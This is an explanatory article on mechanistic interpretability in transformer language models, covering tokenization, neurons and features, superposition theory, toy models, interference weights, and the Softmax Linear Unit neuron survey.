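# Polysemantic neurons, superposition, and how transformer layers turn tokens into meanings and back

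## Tokens, layers, neurons and features

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and it may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. Meaning mostly belongs to words and phrases, so the network has to convert tokens into something like meanings and then back into tokens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, have studied both conversions, largely by examining individual neurons and the layers that contain them.

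### How text becomes tokens

The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the pair of adjacent symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (*Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025). To process a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in a fixed order, so each string has exactly one standard tokenization (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). The merges are based on frequency, not meaning, so frequent strings tend to stay whole while rare ones are split into pieces.

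Tokens don't always match words or meanings. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that "Harvard" is a single token when a space comes before it but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. Each word in "social security" is an ordinary token, but neither holds the meaning of the phrase.

A badly split word can lead the model to a wrong next prediction. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split the word "advanced" artificially in two ways and gave each version to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", which suggests that it treated the final "d" as the start of a new word ("draft", "diet").

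An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A bigram is a run of two, such as "social security" or "Har" + "vard".

### One token's path through the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). This section covers decoder transformers, which predict text from left to right. As an example, it follows the token "security" in an input that contains "social security".

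The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. In Pythia 1B, a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI, this vector has 2,048 entries. The embedding becomes the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

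Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP.

Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. At the position of "security", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including its own, which gives each position a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up value vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "security". A head that puts most of its weight on the previous position can therefore copy over the information that the previous token was "social". A decoder's heads cannot access later positions, so a representation of the whole phrase can form no earlier than its last token.

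The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward layer) works at one position at a time. It is a bank of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation:

a = f(w·h + b)

Here h is the residual stream vector at that position after a rescaling step, w is the neuron's vector of input weights, b is a constant bias, and f is a nonlinear function. The product w·h measures how far h points in the direction of w. The neuron then adds a times its output weight vector to the stream, and the MLP's total contribution is the sum of these additions over all its neurons. Some model families, including Llama, leave out b (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A simple choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The Pythia models use GELU, a similar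 but smooth function.

Gurnee and colleagues give an idealised example of a neuron that detects a two-word phrase. Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(x + y − 1). This gives 1 on "social security", but 0 on "social media" and "national security", because one condition alone only brings the sum to zero. The neuron computes a logical AND, which it could not do without the nonlinearity. Its output weights can then add useful information to the residual stream. For instance, a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" could add both a marker for the phrase and the information that the tower is in Paris.

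In most models, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention in the same layer has added to it. The Pythia models run the two in parallel, so the MLP in their first layer depends only on the current token and cannot respond to a phrase. Researchers count layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer and the earliest one where a Pythia neuron could detect "social security".

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. So the vector at a single position begins as an embedding of "security" and, by the last layer, has become a prediction of the next token, perhaps "benefits".

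### Why researchers look at single neurons

A vector with 2,048 entries need not have 2,048 meaningful entries. Suppose someone rotated every residual stream vector and adjusted every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it to match. The model's output would not change at all, so nothing in the architecture makes entry 17 more meaningful than some slanted direction across many entries. In symbols, if a layer multiplies x by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, one can slip in any rotation O and its inverse:

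xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂)

The rotation changes the intermediate values but not the result. This no longer works if there is a nonlinear f between the two matrices, because f acts on each entry separately and a rotation mixes the entries before f is applied. The individual neurons are then special directions, and researchers say that the activations have a privileged basis. "Neuron" here therefore means only a value just after the nonlinearity, never an entry of the residual stream.

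Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that a privileged basis makes it plausible that meaningful properties line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues found some direct support for this when they looked for signs of two-word compounds in Pythia's activations. The best single neurons predicted the compounds better than the best directions in a randomly mixed version of the same activations. The other half of the theory, that the residual stream has no special axes, fits trained models less well. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that its coordinates are not arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which normalises each dimension separately.

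Researchers call the meaningful properties features, but they have not agreed on a definition. Ferrando and colleagues give the usual one, a human-interpretable property of the input, while Gurnee and colleagues require that most humans would recognise the property. "This text is in French" is a feature under both definitions, as is "this is the phrase social security". The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has argued that the term should also cover properties no human would recognise. The disagreement matters in practice because a search that starts from a list of nameable properties will miss any that people can't name.

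A monosemantic neuron responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues cite a unit in an image model that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They cannot rule out that paws and cars have something deep in common, but they think it is simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

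Gurnee and colleagues concede that the line between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons is subjective, although a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons presumably has one meaning, cutlery, and one that fires for dice and poetry has two. Monosemanticity is also very hard to prove. Their best candidate for a "French text" neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and a neuron's second feature might be too rare to appear in the text a researcher inspects.

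### Four measuring tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether the current token completes "social security", from a weighted sum of the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on text it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Gurnee and colleagues restrict their probes to a few neurons, or even one, to locate a feature. They found neurons that tracked a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive, but switching off such neurons one at a time barely affected the model's answers to questions about those facts.

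The second tool is ablation, which means switching a component off. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average value, and measures how much worse the model predicts, which shows roughly how much the model depends on that component. When the same team ablated one French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the prediction error on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model they studied, which has about 524,000, ablating one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. A small effect is hard to interpret because other neurons may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. A large effect can also be misleading. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a component may push the network into a state that never arises on real text.

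Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run of the same model. Busigin and Pinter ran Llama 2 7B once on "po" + "or" and once on "err" + "or". They copied Layer 1's attention output at the second token from the first run into the second run, then let the remaining layers run normally. Near the end of the network, the patched run's state resembled the model's representation of "poor" more than that of "error", although its input still spelled "error". Unlike a probe, patching can show that a particular component carries information that changes the outcome. The finding holds for the pair of inputs compared, so a general claim needs many pairs.

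The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if all later layers were missing, to show which tokens already score highest. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the method. In the GPT models the post examined, very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and layers after those gave better guesses. The lens takes little compute and needs no training, but it detects only information already in the format of the output. Ferrando and colleagues note that in some models it yields no plausible predictions at all, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

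### Detokenization, retokenization and the shortage of neurons

Researchers have used these tools to test an account from a survey of neurons in *Softmax Linear Units*, where Elhage and colleagues called it very preliminary. On this account, the early layers detokenize: they combine tokens into representations of words, phrases, or words in a particular context. The middle layers work with more abstract properties, and the late layers retokenize, turning representations back into the tokens that the model must output. But an early layer has far fewer neurons than there are phrases to recognise. Elhage and colleagues say an MLP layer typically has four neurons per residual stream dimension, which gives Pythia 1B 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different bigrams. Most never occur, but the meaningful ones that do include compounds, idioms,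 place names and split words in many languages. People's names alone may outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think it likely that GPT-3, which has about five million neurons, has information on more people than it has neurons. A layer therefore can't have a separate neuron for each phrase. The proposed explanation for how it still recognises so many is superposition, in which features share neurons, making each neuron polysemantic.

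## How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers can't count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on invented data whose features they had defined themselves.

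### A network small enough to check

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct x:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one line, x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The matrix W has one column per feature, and each column Wᵢ is an arrow in m-dimensional space, the feature's direction. The vector h is the sum of the arrows of all the features present, each scaled by its value. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same arrow, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero:

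x'ᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The term with j = i is the wanted signal. The other terms are interference, and they vanish for every input only if the arrows are at right angles to one another. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m such arrows, so if n > m, the network must drop some features or accept interference.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that stands for how much the feature would help a real model's predictions:

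L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features, however sparse the features are, because the interference from each extra feature would outweigh the benefit of representing it. The ReLU reduces this interference by setting negative readings to zero. If only one feature is present, interference that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero causes no error, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference too.

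Sparsity determines whether features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions, or 80 in 20, behaved much the same way. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions first.

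With two features and a single dimension, the network can keep the first (W = [1, 0]), keep the second (W = [0, 1]) or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). In the third case, a positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, but the two cancel out if both are present at equal strength. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each option and found that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity or relative importance crosses a threshold, which they compare to a phase change in physics. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results.

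### Five features in two dimensions

Let the pentagon's five arrows have length 1, and number them in order around the circle. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, and the other pairs are 144° apart. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so each arrow has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.309 with its two neighbours, and −0.809 with the other two. Let every bias be −0.309, which cancels the interference from one neighbour.

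Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours' readings are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. Only feature 1 has a nonzero output, though it is lower than the true value of 1.

Suppose features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both present. The value for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0, so the network loses both. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives interference from both, so its value is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. When two neighbours are present, the interference between them cancels the bias, and the network recovers both exactly.

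| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained networks corrected the weak reading by making the arrows longer. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a lone feature with a value of 1 reads exactly 1. Features 1 and 3 still cancel each other out, and the false reading for the feature between them grows to 0.447.

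Superposition works better than dropping some features only when features are rarely active together. Suppose the pentagon uses the longer arrows, and each of its five features is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the others. If each is present 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 2% of inputs. The average squared error, summed over the five features, is then about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for giving two features a dimension each and guessing the average for the other three. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon has the larger error, 1.51 against 0.75.

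Phrases meet this condition unusually well. Most phrases are rare, and "social security" and "Eiffel Tower" can't both end at the same token. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, which did the least harm. Features that often occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room.

### Why high dimensions have so much room

In two dimensions, a third arrow has to overlap heavily with at least one of the others. High-dimensional spaces can fit far more arrows if the angles between them only need to be close to 90°. In m dimensions, the dot product of two random arrows of length 1 is a sum of m small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Pythia 1B's residual stream.

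Large overlaps also become exponentially rare as the dimension m grows. The probability that two random arrows have a dot product larger than ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). One can therefore draw about e^(mε²/4) arrows before expecting one pair to overlap by more than ε. For m = 2,048 and ε = 0.2, that is nearly 800 million arrows, and doubling the dimension squares the number. Elhage and colleagues cite a standard result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, for the same exponential growth.

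A network can use fewer features than the number of arrows that fit, because small overlaps add up. If k features are present at full strength in m dimensions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about √(k/m). In 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.1 for 20 features and 0.3 for 200.

Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse vectors from a few measurements, to argue that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions at a fixed sparsity. Ignoring constant factors, their bound allows about seven features per dimension if each feature is present 5% of the time, and about 145 if each is present 0.1% of the time.

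The number of features a layer can store also depends on the decoder, the method used to read them back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and organises it around the decoder. In theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k². A slower procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation can recover them with a width roughly proportional to k. Even with just two sparse features in one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover almost all of the variation in both, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. A claim that a layer "contains" some number of features is therefore incomplete without a description of how they are read out.

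### Storing a phrase and detecting one

So far the network has only stored features and read them back, and the residual stream does the same. If one layer adds the arrow for "this is the phrase social security" to the stream, a later layer can read it with a dot product. The arrow can point in any direction, so no neuron has to hold the feature.

But some component must first detect the phrase. That requires a logical AND, as in the idealised neuron described earlier, and an MLP can compute an AND only with its neurons.

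If a layer detects more features than it has neurons, the pigeonhole principle implies that at least one neuron responds to more than one feature. Suppose a layer with 8,192 neurons detects 100,000 phrases. Each phrase must change the activation of at least one neuron, or the layer's output would be the same with and without it. Even if each phrase affects only one neuron, some neuron must respond to at least 13 phrases. If each phrase affects ten neurons, the average neuron responds to about 122 phrases.

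This argument proves that phrases share neurons, but not that the phrases sharing a neuron are unrelated. A neuron could respond to the names of 13 cities and still have one meaning. The toy results give some reason to expect unrelated groupings, since mixing features causes more error when they occur together, and phrases from the same context are more likely to occur close together.

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with shared neurons. They trained one to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using a hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. With dense features, each neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.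 At intermediate levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron would look monosemantic to a researcher who examined only its strongest activations.

They then compared these results with real models. They reported from experience, without giving a count, that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. They reasoned that if this layer's job is to separate different interpretations of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, then its features are very sparse, and the toy model predicts that many of them will share neurons. The observation fits the idea that early layers recognise a vast number of rare token combinations, but other processes can also produce polysemantic neurons.

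### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough dimensions for all its features. Two features can have perpendicular directions that both run diagonally to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore say superposition occurs when feature directions overlap and some decoder can recover the features. By this definition, a polysemantic neuron alone does not establish superposition.

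Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, add an account of which features end up sharing. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the five together use two dimensions. Training shifts capacity towards the features where extra capacity would reduce the loss most. The most important features each reach the maximum of one dimension, the least important get none, and the ones in between share what is left.

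In a toy model with squared activations, Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly for the best allocation. Features shared dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much rare large values dominate a quantity, was above 3, the value for a bell curve. Rare features have high kurtosis, so this agrees with the finding about sparsity. It also suggests that a layer may contain both neurons dedicated to single common patterns and neurons shared by several rare ones.

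Chance is a more serious rival explanation, because it can make neurons polysemantic even when there are plenty of them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, a network's weights are random, so one neuron may happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses. The paper shows with theory and experiments that regularisation (a training penalty on, for example, large activations) and noise in the neurons can each cause this.

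If each feature starts out best matched to a random neuron, two given features have a one in N chance of sharing a neuron, where N is the number of neurons. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 of the roughly 500,000 pairs of features would share one. Whether training separates a pair should depend on how often the two features occur together, since sharing a neuron does no harm if they never do. Rare phrases are again likely to remain on a shared neuron. Polysemantic neurons in an early layer therefore fit both explanations, although chance alone can't explain how a layer detects more phrases than it has neurons.

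Some apparent polysemanticity may also be a measurement error. A neuron that fires for both a "bank" that lends money and the "bank" of a river may be responding to the word itself rather than to two unrelated meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses and pairs that expressed the same meaning with different words. The activations consistently overlapped more when the sentences shared a word. In GPT-2, their measure of how much word form outweighs meaning fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the depth of the network, so the problem is worst in the early layers.

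This complicates the example of "die". A first-layer neuron that fires on the token in both English and German may only be detecting the token, before the network has separated the two languages. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form in GPT-2, they reclassified only about 6% to 10% of the neurons it had flagged. They consider this share a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word, but they don't conclude that superposition is an illusion.

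### Limits on computing with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair among n on/off features, provided only a few are present at once. The simple design uses one neuron per pair, or about n²/2 neurons, but this layer shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are present. The average of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair indicates whether that pair is present. Other features may activate a few of these neurons, but seldom most of them, so the average stays close to the right answer.

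The number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. For inputs that are themselves in superposition, the abstract gives about n^(2/3) and a theorem in the body gives about √n, both ignoring logarithmic factors, which are large. In the simplest case, where each input feature has its own dimension, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to log⁸n/ε² to keep errors below ε. For 10,000 features, log⁸n is about 52 million, more than the 50 million pairs. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it guarantees no saving at this size, though a real network might need fewer neurons than the proof uses.

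Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A successful probe for "social security" is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned to detect the phrase.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved an upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. A network that can compute any chosen list of n ANDs needs different weights for different lists, and there are so many possible lists that the weights must hold at least about n log n bits of information. In the paper's model, a layer with m neurons has m² weights, each with a fixed number of bits, so it can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. The number of features that m dimensions can store is much larger, growing exponentially with m. The paper also gave a design that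 comes close to the limit on computation when few features are present at once.

If the unknown constant is 1, m²/log₂m is about five million for m = 8,192. This is only a rough guide, since a real MLP has differently shaped matrices. Five million is about 600 times the number of neurons and about one five-hundredth of the 2.5 billion possible bigrams. By sharing neurons among features, an MLP could plausibly represent the meaningful phrases of many languages, but not every possible pair of tokens.

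Hänni and colleagues' layer computes about n²/2 ANDs with far fewer than n neurons. This is consistent with the limit because the layer always computes the same complete set, and its weights don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. A language model has to learn which of the 2.5 billion bigrams are worth detecting, so Adler and Shavit's count seems to fit that task better.

It is less clear that trained networks compute this way. Hänni and colleagues object that Elhage's toy models involve almost no computation, and that Scherlis's model does part of its computation outside superposition. For example, every input and output in the absolute-value network has its own dimension, and features share only the neurons in between. Elhage and colleagues ran into a related problem with an earlier version, which had ReLU neurons but only had to copy its input. Training set the biases so that the neurons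 behaved linearly, and the network never used the nonlinearity. They left open whether the absolute value is typical of computation in superposition or a special case.

The theory is still disputed, and Shi and colleagues' 2026 survey has separate sections on "the compressed-computation dispute" and "the existence-versus-use gap". In favour of the theory, Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The technique routes inputs into shared channels, each associated with particular outputs.

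### Interference in the weights

When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets the original toy model as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. In an ideal copying circuit, the matrix WᵀW would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the pentagon, the off-diagonal entries are 0.309 and −0.809. Olah and colleagues call such entries interference weights. They are real connections that do nothing useful and exist only because the features had to share space.

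Olah and colleagues trained two networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so discarding the small weights would not remove them. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

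A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) reported evidence from a trained language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a one-layer transformer that passes a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens through a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They multiplied the embedding by the unembedding to find how strongly each input token directly promotes each output token. The token "IN" most strongly promoted "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Whenever this connection affected the output, it made the prediction worse, but it did little damage in practice because other parts of the model outweighed it.

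Turner and colleagues then expanded the whole model into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. The "IN" example is unusually clear because it involves only tokens, so it doesn't depend on how features are defined. But that connection bypasses the MLP, so it demonstrates interference between stored tokens, not computation by shared neurons.

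## The neuron survey that suggested the two-stage picture

Studying neurons one at a time reveals little when features share them. By 2022, researchers at Anthropic had put a lot of effort into understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary language models, with almost no progress. So in *Softmax Linear Units*, published that June, Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a new activation function that they hoped would push each feature onto its own neuron. They then explored neurons at different depths in these models. Many neurons near the input appeared to do what they called "de-tokenization," and many near the output appeared to do what they called "re-tokenization."

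### An activation function that makes neurons compete

In an ordinary model, a neuron's activation depends only on its own input. The GELU function, for example, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for large positive ones. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the neurons in the layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

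SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons, and the function multiplies each input by its softmax weight. The weights sum to one, so a neuron with a large input leaves less weight for the others.

In a layer of four neurons, an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out as roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), so a feature on a single neuron passes through almost intact. An input of (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a feature spread evenly over the four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) also shrinks by three quarters, even though it is exactly as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), so the loss comes from spreading the feature out and not from the smaller numbers.

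Neurons that are active together also weaken one another. For example, activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this effect competitive inhibition. Training should therefore favour weights that put each feature on one neuron and keep few neurons active at a time.

### The cost of SoLU and the extra LayerNorm

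SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Superposition theory predicts such a loss, because a network has room for fewer features if they can't share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which puts every list on the same scale. With this change, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The comparison covered models ranging from one layer to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. On individual tests, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

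The researchers had added the LayerNorm hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, but they came to believe that it also let superposition back in. For example, SoLU turns the input (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). It turns a weaker input spread over two neurons, (1, 0, 1, 0), into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0), so the largest entry is about a tenth of the first vector's. LayerNorm then undoes this suppression by rescaling the two vectors to equal length, giving about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, −1, 1, −1).

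The same cancellation holds for every input. The softmax divides all its entries by one shared number, and LayerNorm ignores any shared factor, so

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The model would behave identically with the function on the right, which has no softmax. The shared divisor changes only the activations researchers read, because they read them before the LayerNorm. That function keeps the exponential, which still makes the largest entries dominate the rest, so some pressure towards single neurons remains.

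Elhage and colleagues suggested that the models have two tiers of features. Some are each represented by a single neuron and dominate the activations whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons as small activations and have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active and LayerNorm scales them up.

The researchers checked this on a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One author sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was large, but he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, and this could have biased his judgement.

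The recovery in performance is also what Elhage and colleagues called circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models caught up with ordinary ones once features could share neurons again. But LayerNorm may also have helped by making training easier, which is why the researchers first added it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### The blinded test

To find out whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 random neurons from each model, 600 in all. Some of the authors evaluated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages of text, with the tokens that strongly activated it highlighted in shades of red. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "the word apple" or "any phrase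 relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In the models with up to 40 layers, the evaluators judged about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the 64-layer gap is about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank. The largest model's neurons may have represented more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in very deep models.

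Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Its score fell about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the activation function may explain only part of the improvement.

The evaluators also applied different standards. One judged about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two about 40%, while all three judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The strict evaluator was less willing to overlook weak activations that didn't fit the pattern. A forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, recommended repeating the survey with a larger sample and noted that the companion video made a stronger claim than the paper, describing the difference between the models as "night and day".

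### What the neurons responded to at each depth

The survey by depth was separate and much looser. Chris Olah did most of it, and the paper presents selected examples and does not attempt a systematic account or a comparison with ordinary models.

The one-layer model gave the firmest results because researchers can check a neuron's apparent meaning against its weights. Apart from complications with LayerNorm, a neuron in this model affects the output in only one way. Its output weights, multiplied by the unembedding, show which tokens it makes more likely and by how much. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as random-looking strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. Its weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, as expected of a base64 detector.

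Later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar feature in a one-layer model with 512 ordinary ReLU neurons instead of SoLU ones. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. One of these directions was highly specific to base64 text. No single neuron matched it. The closest had a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also fired on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. SoLU therefore probably didn't create the base64 feature, but it helped give the feature its own neuron.

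Elhage and colleagues drew their examples for the larger models from networks with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Many neurons in the early layers responded to words or compounds made of several tokens. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Others responded to a token only in a particular context. Three neurons each fired on "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and none of them fired on the English word. Another group distinguished the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and HTML.

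"Detokenization" in the original sense covers both joining tokens and telling apart different uses of the same token. Busigin and Pinter use the word only for the first, assembling word pieces into a representation of the word. The two tasks require different information. To detect "Trending", a neuron needs information about the previous token, "Trend", whereas detecting the German "die" requires information about the language of the surrounding text, which many different tokens can provide.

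The early neurons often came in families of the form "token X in language Y". In several cases, a neuron in a small model appeared to split into more specific ones in a larger model. For instance, a small model had a neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, while a larger model had neurons for particular tokens in German. This fits the idea that small models are short of neurons, although the researchers did not investigate the pattern in detail.

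In the middle layers, many neurons seemed to represent more abstract properties. One fired on numbers only when they counted people, whether they were written as digits or words. The paper also mentions a feature for any clause that describes music. Some neurons fitted no obvious category, such as one that seemed to help the model read the columns of a plain-text table.

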